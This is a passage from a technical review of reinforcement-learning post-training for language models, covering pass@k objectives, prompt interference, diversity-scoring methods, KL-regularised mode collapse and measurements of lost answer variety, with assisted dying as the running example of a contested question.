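The last fraction is the chance that a wrong response lands in a group made up entirely of failures. For groups of eight responses and $k = 4$, the formulas give:

| Correct out of 8 | GRPO: correct, wrong | Pass@4: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
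| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +1.00, −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.52, −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.12, −0.12 |
| 7 | +0.38, −2.65 | 0, 0 |

Averaging removes the credit that wrong answers get by luck and leaves them with negative advantages. Wherever the pass@4 advantages are not zero, the ratio between those of right and wrong answers is the same as in GRPO, because both methods' advantages add up to zero within a prompt. The analytical version is therefore GRPO with a weight on each prompt. The weight is zero when fewer than $k$ responses are wrong, because every group then contains a correct response.

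The advantages are also smaller overall, which slows training as $k$ grows. Chen and colleagues found that $k = 4$, 8 and 16 all worked on mazes. With a higher learning rate, $k = 8$ learned faster than $k = 4$.

### Unbiased estimates and max@k

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, had published a closely related method, PKPO, a few months earlier. Dividing by $\sigma$, as in the formulas above, changes the size of the update from prompt to prompt. PKPO avoids this with an estimate whose average over many batches equals the true pass@k gradient. If $c$ of $n$ responses are correct, the trainer multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by

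$$r_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if correct} \\[2mm] \dfrac{k}{n}\left(1-\dbinom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\dbinom{n-1}{k-1}\right) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

With two correct responses out of eight and $k = 4$, a correct response scores 0.50 and a wrong one 0.36. The wrong response gets a positive score because most groups of four that contain it also contain a correct response. Once the trainer subtracts a baseline, only the difference between the two scores affects training. The formula works for any $k$ up to the number of responses, whereas earlier methods required $k$ to equal that number.

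Some rewards are not simply 0 or 1, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. For these, Walder and Karkhanis replace pass@k with *max@k*, the expected highest reward among $k$ samples. Sort the rewards so that $g_1 \le \dots \le g_n$. The $i$-th reward is then the highest in $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ of the possible groups, which gives the estimate

$$\text{max@}k \approx \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,g_i$$

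Suppose four programs pass 20, 50, 60 and 90 percent of the tests and $k = 2$. Of the six possible pairs, the 90 percent program is best in three, the 60 percent program in two and the 50 percent program in one. The estimate is $(50 + 2\times 60 + 3\times 90)/6 \approx 73$ percent, compared with a plain average of 55 percent.

To reduce noise, PKPO credits each response with how much it raises the best score in its group. The 90 percent program beats its three possible partners by 70, 40 and 30 points, so it gets the average, 47, and the weakest program gets zero. No response can get a negative value. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that this makes the gradient noisier than necessary. Their method, MaxPO, takes the average maximum of the groups that contain a response and subtracts the average maximum of the groups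 that do not. From best to worst, the four programs then get +33, −7, −13 and −13 points, which add up to zero apart from rounding.

MaxPO's pass@256, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, was 5.2 percent higher than PKPO's on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4 percent higher on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts. Takashiro and colleagues show that for 0/1 rewards, the analytical advantage differs from theirs only in scale, so the two methods are much the same despite their different derivations.

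### Results on puzzles, mazes and mathematics

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary RLVR with the analytical version of pass@k training, using Clip-Higher and DAPO's token-level loss in both. They also tried pass@k training followed by a stage of ordinary RLVR. The puzzles are from Enigmata, a collection of 36 types of logic and number puzzle, and the mathematics results average four sets of competition problems. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k, in percent, from eight samples per question:

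| Model and task | Before RL | Ordinary RLVR | Pass@k | Pass@k, then ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 24.6 / 54.9 | 28.8 / 57.6 | 29.0 / 60.9 | 31.4 / 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 1.1 / 10.8 | 5.1 / 10.9 | 5.0 / 15.4 | 5.5 / 14.0 |

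Compared with ordinary RLVR, pass@k training raised pass@k in every row. It left pass@1 within a point of the ordinary result, or improved it.

Much of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's large gain came from one category, cryptographic puzzles. The model solved 1.2 percent of these after ordinary RLVR, 14.0 percent after pass@k training and 96.9 percent after the second stage. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8 percent with ordinary RLVR alone, which may be why pass@k training added so little for that model. The two-stage models also had more training than the models that stopped after the first stage.

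On mazes drawn in text, ordinary RLVR gave the 7-billion-parameter model an average pass@1 of 13.9 percent and a pass@k of 14.4, so the extra attempts probably helped very little. Analytical pass@k training raised the two figures to 47.7 and 65.0. Bootstrap sampling, which approximates the same objective, reached only 16.8 and 26.7. This large difference suggests that success on this task depends partly on whether noise keeps a run stuck on a plateau.

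On the puzzles, entropy fell to a low level under ordinary RLVR but stayed higher under pass@k training, where it rose from about step 200. On the mazes, wrong answers became more varied under pass@k training, while their variety did not change under ordinary RLVR. The model trained with pass@k had learned to try different routes when it was uncertain.

The change in prompt weights probably affects entropy because pass@k training gives no weight to easy prompts, where Cui and colleagues found that updates lower entropy most.

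Chen and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the benefit of pass@k training. Rewarding 10, 30 or 50 percent of wrong responses made the model worse, so the benefit doesn't come from rewarding mistakes indiscriminately. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 or 0.003 did worse than pass@k training, and 0.005 could make the model collapse. Ignoring easy problems altogether delayed the plateau in ordinary RLVR but did not prevent it. Reward kept rising only when the advantages shrank gradually as accuracy increased.

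Walder and Karkhanis found a clearer drop in single-attempt performance. They trained Gemma 2 9B with $k = 1$ and with $k = 8$. On MATH, the larger $k$ raised pass@16 from 42.6 to 48.4 percent but lowered pass@1 from 22.2 to 20.7 percent. On code, it raised pass@16 from 61.0 to 71.9 percent and lowered pass@1 from 37.7 to 35.8 percent. The largest drop in pass@1 was for Llama 3.1 8B on code, from 67.4 to 63.6 percent.

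The trade-off disappeared on a much harder task, the easy public subset of the abstract visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Ordinary training of Gemma stalled there at a pass@1 of 2.0 percent, while training with $k = 8$ reached 26.7 percent. When Walder and Karkhanis started with $k = 8$ and switched to $k = 1$ after 1,500 steps, the final model had a higher pass@k than a model trained the ordinary way for every $k$ above 1, and its pass@1 was no lower.

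### Interference between prompts

Training on pass@k can lower pass@1, even though the two objectives push in the same direction on every prompt. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this drop to the parameters that all prompts share. An update that helps the model with one prompt can hurt it on another, which the paper calls negative *prompt interference*.

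Write $\nabla J_1$ for the gradient of pass@1 averaged over all prompts. The *agreement score* of a prompt $x$ measures whether improving on $x$ also improves the average:

$$a(x) = \nabla p(x)\cdot \nabla J_1$$

A small pass@k step then changes average pass@1 in proportion to

$$\nabla J_k \cdot \nabla J_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,k(1-p(x))^{k-1}\,a(x)\,\big]$$

In ordinary training all the weights are 1 and the expression is the squared length of $\nabla J_1$, which cannot be negative, but pass@k weights can make the expression negative. Suppose that 90 percent of prompts have a success rate of 0.9 and an agreement score of +1, and the other 10 percent have a success rate of 0.1 and a score of −2. The unweighted average is $0.9 - 0.2 = +0.7$. With the weights for $k = 8$, the easy prompts contribute almost nothing and the hard ones contribute $0.1 \times 3.83 \times (-2)$. The total is about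 −0.77, so the step raises pass@8 and lowers pass@1.

This happens only if the gradients from the hard prompts oppose those from the other prompts. If no prompt has a negative agreement score, the pass@1 and pass@k gradients can't conflict for any $k$.

Barakat and colleagues looked for such prompts in MATH. They selected 464 problems that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model solved more than 85 percent of the time and 86 that it solved less than 10 percent of the time. Agreement scores were positive for the easy problems and negative for the hard ones. The average score was positive, but applying the weights made it negative. The same reversal occurred with a 7-billion-parameter model, even though there were only 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones. These tests left out problems of medium difficulty and used only the final hidden layer's gradients, so they show that the conflict can occur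 but not how strong it is in an ordinary training run.

In a second experiment, Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 for 500 steps, in five independent runs with 2,000 problems each. On 500 held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8 to 85.5 percent, while pass@1 fell from 70.1 to 67.7 percent. The cosine similarity between the pass@8 and pass@1 gradients fell from +0.03 to −0.25. It turned negative by step 125, before most of the loss in pass@1, which fits the proposed mechanism. But the experiment compares the trained models only with their starting point. Matching runs trained on pass@1 would show how much of the loss is due to the pass@8 objective.

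Chen and colleagues may have seen so little of this because their 7-billion-parameter model solved under 5 percent of the puzzles before training. When nearly every prompt is hard, pass@k weights the prompts nearly equally, and its gradient is close to a multiple of the ordinary one. Barakat and colleagues began with a model that solved 70 percent of its test problems on a single attempt, so pass@8 gave almost no weight to many of the problems the model could already solve.

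A gentler weighting might avoid the loss. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, argue that pass@1 suffers when the weight on mostly solved prompts drops to zero. They maximise

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

which approaches the average reward as $\beta$ goes to zero and the highest possible reward as $\beta$ grows. For 0/1 rewards and $\beta = 2$, the weight on a prompt is 1.95 at a success rate of 0.1, 0.76 at 0.5 and 0.47 at 0.9. Hard prompts still count for more, but the model keeps practising the easy ones. Jiang and colleagues report that this improved pass@k on six mathematics benchmarks while pass@1 stayed level or rose.

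### Scoring a set for variety

Pass@k encourages different attempts only indirectly, because a set of identical attempts is less likely to contain a success. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reward variety directly. Their objective scores a set of $n$ responses by multiplying its average reward by the share of distinct strategies in it:

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\right)\times\frac{\text{number of distinct strategies}}{n}$$

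Because the two factors multiply, neither a varied set of failures nor a set of identical successes scores well.

A second language model, the judge, sorts the responses by strategy, under instructions to ignore wording, arithmetic errors and the final answer. It puts gibberish and bare guesses in a separate category that doesn't count as a strategy, so the model being trained can't raise its score by writing nonsense. In the main experiments, the trainer sampled eight responses per prompt and scored all 70 possible sets of four. A response's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of all the sets.

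Suppose the eight responses to the quadratic are five correct factorings, two correct solutions by completing the square, and one factoring with a sign error. The advantages are:

| Response | GRPO | Pass@4 | Poly-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring, correct | +0.38 | 0 | −0.007 |
| Completing the square, correct | +0.38 | 0 | +0.054 |
| Factoring, sign error | −2.65 | 0 | −0.071 |

Poly-EPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its numbers are comparable only with each other. GRPO treats the two correct methods alike, and pass@4 gives no training signal because every set of four contains a success. Only Poly-EPO raises the rarer correct method relative to the common one, which is needed to stop the drift towards factoring.

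Poly-EPO can also reward a wrong answer. Orney and colleagues show that the same calculation applied to pass@n gives a wrong response $-p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is never positive. Under Poly-EPO, if seven responses factor correctly and the eighth tries a new method and fails, the eighth gets +0.063 and each of the others gets −0.009. Orney and colleagues want this effect, since a promising method may need several attempts before it works. But the objective would equally reward a new method that could never work, as long as the judge counted it as a strategy.

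The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems and compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that adds a bonus for unusual strategies to each response's reward. On six benchmarks, Poly-EPO solved up to 20 percent more problems, and its advantage in pass@k grew with $k$. The base model overtook both versions of GRPO by $k = 32$. During training, the number of distinct strategies among correct responses began to fall after about 200 steps with GRPO, stayed flat with the bonus and rose steadily with Poly-EPO.

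The same judge counted these strategies and supplied the training signal, so the count could have risen because the model learned what the judge classifies as different. Other measurements make this less likely to be the full explanation. Poly-EPO's responses to the same problem diverged at earlier tokens than GRPO's. Its final answers were also more varied, yet majority voting was at least as accurate. Orney and colleagues did not use pass@k training as a baseline, so the case that scoring variety directly adds value beyond it rests mainly on the argument about advantages.

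One of their smaller experiments comes closer to a question with many acceptable answers. They asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model for any pair of numbers satisfying an equation such as $y = x^2+3x+7$, and counted two answers as different whenever the numbers differed. Although the checker would have accepted infinitely many answers, GRPO quickly settled on a single successful strategy. Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO.

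That count depended on the answers themselves. The judge in the mathematics experiments ignores the final answer. With the same instructions, it could put two responses on assisted dying in one category if both weighed harms against benefits, even if one favoured legalisation and the other opposed it.

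## Why high entropy need not mean a range of stances

Responses to a contested question can differ in the side they take or only in their wording, and entropy counts both kinds of difference. If every response takes one identifiable stance, the entropy of the responses splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(S) + \sum_s p(s)\,H(Y \mid S=s)$$

Here $Y$ is the response, $S$ is its stance and $p(s)$ is the probability of stance $s$. $H(S)$ is the entropy over stances, and the sum is the average entropy of wording within a stance.

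Suppose a model has eight equally likely answers on assisted dying, all in favour of legalisation. Its response entropy is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats, all of it from differences in wording. A second model has two equally likely answers, one in favour and one against. It has a wider range of stances but only a third of the entropy, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, all of it from the difference in stance.

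The two parts can also move in opposite directions. A model that splits evenly between two stances, with two equally likely wordings of each, has 1.39 nats of entropy. If training shifts the split to 95/5 and gives each stance eight equally likely wordings, total entropy rises to 2.28 nats while stance entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20.

Yu and colleagues derive the same split for correct solutions, with solution strategies in place of stances. The equation requires each response to have exactly one label, so an even-handed essay needs its own category. If a judge sometimes labels the same response differently, the sum is too high by the entropy of the labels given the response.

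### Stance in the token average

Trainers usually log the average entropy per token, which barely reflects the range of stances. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) shows that, for responses of a fixed length, the entropy of a whole response equals the expected sum of its token entropies. A 500-token answer with an average of 0.3 nats per token therefore has 150 nats of entropy. An even split between two stances contributes 0.69 nats of that, less than half a percent. If the model began to take the same side every time and its wording stayed as varied as before, the average would fall from 0.3 to 0.2986 nats, a change too small to notice on a training curve.

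For the same reason, some variety can remain when average token entropy is near zero. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, GTPO drove token entropy close to zero, yet the two models trained with it kept 84 and 86 percent of the base models' effective number of strategies. (Keeping 84 percent could mean a fall from 2 strategies to 1.7, or from 1.2 to 1, which would be a complete loss of variety.) DAPO, which includes Clip-Higher, kept 91 and 89 percent, slightly less than the 94 and 90 percent that plain GRPO kept. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

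Wu and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models trained from the same starting model. Skywork-OR1 had lower token entropy than AceReason (0.16 against 0.23 nats), but its final answers were slightly more varied (answer entropy of 0.54 against 0.50). The order was the same on all five benchmarks.

Semantic entropy is a more direct measure. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) sample several responses, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy from each group's total probability. In mathematics, they group responses by final answer. Grouping by stance instead would give an estimate of $H(S)$. But Cao and colleagues treat high semantic entropy as a sign that a problem is hard, and order their training problems from low to high semantic entropy. On assisted dying, a high value could instead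 mean that the model gives several defensible answers.

### The optimum of a KL-regularised objective

How a model divides its answers among stances depends partly on which distribution would maximise its training objective. With a reference KL penalty, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\beta$ measures the pressure from reward. It is one divided by the penalty's weight, so it runs the opposite way from the $\beta$ in the earlier formula for the KL loss: a larger $\beta$ now means a weaker penalty. The optimum is

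$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this expression into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln Z - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\Big)$$

The policy does not affect $Z$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so only this target distribution maximises the objective.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself is often narrow, so better exploration or more computing power would not help. Their argument rests on the ratio between two responses, in which $Z$ cancels:

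$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)}\;e^{\beta\,(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}$$

Suppose the base model favours legal assisted dying in 70 percent of its answers and opposes it in 30 percent, and that all responses with the same stance get the same reward. If the majority stance's reward is 0.1 higher and $\beta = 10$, the odds of that stance grow by a factor of $e^1 \approx 2.72$, from 2.33 to 6.34, or a split of about 86/14. With $\beta = 50$, they grow by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$.

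| $\beta$ | Gap of 0.1 for the majority stance | Equal rewards | Gap of 0.1 for the minority stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86/14 | 70/30 | 46/54 |
| 50 | 99.7/0.3 | 70/30 | 1.5/98.5 |

A small difference in reward can thus nearly eliminate either stance. The rewards within a stance need not be identical. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows that if every response on one side earns at least $\Delta$ more than every response on the other, the odds of the higher-reward side grow by a factor of at least $e^{\beta\Delta}$. The paper notes that a slight majority among the people whose preferences trained the reward model can produce such a gap. An answer key gives rewards of 0 or 1, so its gap is either zero or ten times the gap in the example.

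Commonly used penalties are much weaker than those in the table. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a penalty weight of 0.001, which corresponds to $\beta = 1000$. If the base model gave two responses equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 then makes the better-rewarded one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

Reversing the direction of the KL penalty, so that it averages over the base model's responses, weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. When the reward gap favours the majority, GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for this case would turn the 70/30 split into about 84/16 at a penalty weight of 0.1 and about 95/5 at 0.02. If the rewards are equal, the split stays at 70/30.

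GX-Chen and colleagues count even this last result as a failure, because they call a target diverse only if it gives high probability to every high-reward response. That standard is reasonable when the base model almost never writes a particular correct proof, since changing the penalty's strength will not make that proof more likely relative to the common one. The standard is less obviously right for stances, where a 70/30 split may be acceptable. However, that split reflects the base model's training text and need not match the opinions of any population.

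*SAGE* (2026) goes further and describes the same objective as increasingly concentrating probability on responses the base model already favours. The ratio formula doesn't support this for equally rewarded responses, because it implies that the probability of a rare response relative to a common one doesn't change.

### Equal rewards in practice

Training can miss this optimum by a wide margin. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 otherwise. The optimum would have kept the base model's proportions of 1s and 2s. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred.

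Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how two outcomes drift apart when training maximises expected reward alone:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_iA_i - p_jA_j$$

This is the continuous-time form of the drift that made completing the square less common relative to factoring. If both outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one becomes even more common relative to the other. The equation doesn't establish Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation. The advantages are positive only while the model still produces responses that the checker rejects, and adding a KL penalty changes the objective and therefore the equation.

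In the two-number task, badly formatted answers probably kept the drift going early in training. By the time nearly every answer passed, a run might have stopped sampling one of the numbers. Trainers estimate the gradient from sampled responses, so if an answer never appears, training doesn't directly raise its probability again.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. If $z$ is the accepted response with the highest probability under the base model, MARA raises the reward of every other accepted response $y$ by $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$. With one wording per stance and $\beta = 10$, the reward for the 30 percent stance rises by 0.085, and the optimum becomes 50/50. In the two-number task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

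MARA equalises the probabilities of accepted responses, though, and many responses can express the same stance. If the reward accepted eight wordings in favour of legalisation and two against it, the target would be 80% in favour and 20% against.

In a second experiment, on creative prompts from real chats, variety in wording rose while variety in meaning fell. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and measured the variety of its answers in three ways. After GRPO, variety in short word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while variety in meaning, computed from numerical representations of the text, fell from 0.220 to 0.193. MARA with the usual KL penalty had a higher word score than GRPO, 0.543, but a lower meaning score, 0.186. MARA slightly increased the average number of distinct kinds of answer, from 4.01 in the base model to 4.14.

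### Assisted dying under each remedy

When training maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus on whole responses, with no KL penalty, the optimal policy is $\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the weight of the bonus. This policy does not depend on the base model's probabilities. All responses with the same reward are equally likely, so a stance's share depends on how many accepted wordings it has.

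Suppose the base model favours legalisation in two wordings, with a probability of 35 percent each, and opposes it in six wordings of 5 percent each. The reward accepts all eight. Leaving rejected responses aside, the optima are:

| Regularisation | In favour/against | Response entropy (nats) | Stance entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 70/30 | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| KL penalty and entropy bonus, equal weights | 47/53 | 1.97 | 0.69 |
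| Entropy bonus only | 25/75 | 2.08 | 0.56 |

With the bonus alone, response entropy reaches its maximum, but stance entropy is lower than under the KL penalty. The majority of responses has switched from for to against because the case against has more wordings. Real answers have far more than eight possible wordings. If one stance takes ten more words to defend and each of these words has a synonym, the extra words multiply its number of wordings by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

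In practice, trainers use bonuses that reward the average uncertainty per token, which weakens the effect of length. These bonuses push towards equal probabilities for the tokens at each position, so the split between stances depends on how many tokens lead to each one. If three opening words lead to opposition and one leads to support, giving each word equal probability again produces 25% support and 75% opposition.

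An entropy bonus also does not guarantee that training reaches its optimum. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to move across a grid with four equally rewarded regions. Even with an entropy bonus, the policy put most of its probability on one region.

Clip-Higher has no effect on this question if the checker accepts every response, because all the advantages are then zero, and DAPO would discard the prompt. Suppose the checker accepts only answers in favour, and six of eight responses are in favour. The tokens in the two opposing responses lose probability, and the higher upper limit does not prevent this. It lets the probability of each token in an unusual phrase in a favourable response rise by up to 28 percent instead of 20. Any entropy this adds is likely to be variety in how the model states the approved view. If the checker accepted only the opposing answers, the same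 limit would let the words that introduce the rarer stance gain probability faster.

Pass@k training also gives no gradient when every response passes, because the prompt's weight, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, is then zero. If only the 70 percent stance passes, the weight for $k = 8$ is $8 \times 0.3^7 \approx 0.002$, so training nearly stops while the model still gives the rejected stance in 30 percent of its answers. Pass@k training can therefore preserve a minority stance whose share ordinary RLVR would keep reducing. If only the 30 percent stance passes, the weight is 0.66, and training continues until that stance is common enough that eight samples almost always include it.

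Pass@k does not reward responses for covering both stances. When the checker accepts either stance, eight responses get full marks whether all eight agree or four take each side. A model that splits 70/30 between the stances and one that splits 99.7/0.3 both have a pass@8 of 100 percent, but the chance that eight samples contain both stances is 94 percent for the first model and 2 percent for the second.

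The split of entropy, the KL-regularised optimum and its 70/30 arithmetic, and the zero gradient when every response passes all follow from the definitions. The advantage for stances with more wordings also follows mathematically, but only for a bonus on whole responses and at its optimum. Experiments are needed to show whether the per-token bonuses in use shift stances in this way, and whether the rare tokens that Clip-Higher protects ever introduce a different stance. All of these calculations assume that the contested question is among the training prompts. In RLVR on mathematics and code it isn't, so any change in stance has to come through the shared parameters, and no formula here predicts its direction.

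### Keeping rare stances within reach

The best argument for the entropy remedies on contested questions is that a model that still samples rare tokens may still be able to express rare stances. In one sense this is guaranteed, because *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every option some probability if the reference model does. The paper concludes that this rules out mode collapse.

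Wu and colleagues distinguish between answers that are formally possible and answers that users can get in practice. At $\beta = 50$, the minority stance in the example has a probability of 0.29 percent, so someone who asks the question once will almost certainly not see it. It has a 25 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 1,040 samples.

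Reachability matters more for later training, because reinforcement learning can directly reward only what the model samples. A stance with a probability of 30 percent appears in 94 percent of groups of eight samples, while one with a probability of 0.29 percent appears in about 2 percent. A model that still produces a range of stances often is therefore a much better starting point for training that rewards such a range.

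Token entropy helps preserve a range of stances only if it occurs where the stances diverge, and the same amount spread over synonyms would not help. If every answer begins with "Yes" or "No" and the rest follows from that word, the entropy at the first token equals the entropy over stances, so a method that preserves it also preserves the split. A bonus aimed at positions with two close candidates, as in PAEC, might do this if the training prompts included contested questions.

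A stance that has nearly vanished from a model's ordinary answers can still be recovered. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individual autonomy versus group loyalty. The models soon chose that side on nearly all held-out questions. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when instructed to, and at recognising which of two answers expressed it.

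In Llama-3.1, both abilities fell to near zero. Dierking and colleagues then trained it briefly to match answers to views. This raised both abilities above 90 percent on held-out questions and left the model's default stance largely unchanged. Some of the recovery may be due to the similar wording of the two tasks. The recovery also required labelled examples of both views, which training on mathematics and code does not supply.

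## What training on mathematics and code does to answers on contested questions

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, training on mathematics had some effect on responses to other kinds of prompt, but the experiments did not measure the models' stances. The most detailed evidence on value-laden prompts comes from a single family of open models, in which most of the narrowing of answers happened before RLVR began.

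### Following one model through its training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the answers of 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters each were in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see where variety disappears.

All the models start from the same base model. The Think version, which reasons in writing before it answers, went through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally RLVR. The Instruct version, which answers directly, started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and went through the same three stages with different data. Six further models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement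 learning. Their rewards covered mathematics, code, instruction-following or a general mixture, and two of the six trained for longer on mathematics or code.

Karouzos and colleagues used 15 tasks, from summarisation to story writing, with about 500 prompts for most of them. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. For the Think models they deleted the written reasoning first, so the results concern only the final answers.

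Their main measure is embedding distance. A separate network turns each answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and the distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $K = 16$ answers:

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The first measure is zero when all 16 vectors point the same way. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to compute an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16. A third measure counts distinct short word sequences, with a correction for length. The fourth uses a classifier to judge whether the sentences of one answer imply or contradict those of another. Its score is near 0 if the answers imply one another, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if they contradict one another more than they agree.

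The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Model | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | none | none | −7 | 93 |

RL, the stage that the entropy remedies act on, moved the average by no more than 5 points in either of the two full pipelines. The two averages moved in opposite directions, although both pipelines used the same RL method. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had so little variety left that RL could only add some, whereas Instruct still had some to lose. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Instruct lost variety equal to 37 percent of the base model's during RL, and Think lost none.

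### What the fine-tuning stage contained

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early collapse to learning from only two teachers. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote most of the solutions in mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers to chat and safety prompts. Where those prompts touched on a contested question, Think had only one model's answers to imitate. The developers also filtered out examples whose reasoning excessively reflected Chinese political values, so they deliberately narrowed the range of stances in at least one respect.

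About 72 percent of the 2.3 million examples were mathematics, science or code, and only about 4 percent were ordinary chat. So this stage was also largely training on mathematics and code, but through imitation instead of reward. The loss of variety on contested prompts might have come from DeepSeek-R1's chat answers or spread from the other examples, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

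The evidence that the number of teachers affects variety is weaker on contested prompts than elsewhere. Instruct's fine-tuning data came from more sources than Think's, including several GPT models, and on the median task this data restored 40 percent of the variety that Think's fine-tuning had removed. It restored only 13 percent on PRISM, the more relevant of the study's two tests of value-laden prompts. On WildBench, the other test, variety fell further than it had with Think's data.

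### PRISM and WildBench

Karouzos and colleagues use two datasets, PRISM and WildBench, to test whether post-training imposes a single perspective. PRISM contains conversations between language models and people from many countries, and was built to study how people differ in what they want from a model. WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users, many of which have nothing to do with values, so the PRISM results deserve more weight.

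The table gives the embedding distance on both, along with two measures of quality: how often GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the model's PRISM answers to the base model's, and accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | PRISM distance | WildBench distance | Preferred to base on PRISM (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.408 | 0.335 | | 56 |
| Think | 0.091 | 0.173 | 94 | 93 |
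| Instruct | 0.090 | 0.118 | 91 | 80 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.393 | 0.313 | 52 | 61 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics, longer | 0.398 | 0.316 | 56 | 55 |
| RL-Zero, code | 0.367 | 0.262 | 62 | 58 |
| RL-Zero, code, longer | 0.394 | 0.315 | 52 | 60 |
| RL-Zero, instruction-following | 0.400 | 0.300 | 53 | 50 |
| RL-Zero, general | 0.372 | 0.279 | 63 | 61 |

On PRISM, Think's answers were 78 percent less varied than the base model's, one of the steepest falls in the study. Fine-tuning accounts for 75 points of this fall and DPO for 3. RL raised the distance between answers from 0.089 to 0.091. On WildBench, the total loss of variety was 48 percent, and RL recovered 6 points.

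Variety in wording rose over the same stages. Think's score for distinct word sequences on PRISM rose from 0.24 to 0.74, while its effective number of different answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6. Judged by wording alone, the models would seem to have become more diverse with post-training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied phrasing to express nearly the same content. Part of the rise in the wording score may be because base models are prone to repeating themselves, which would lower their score.

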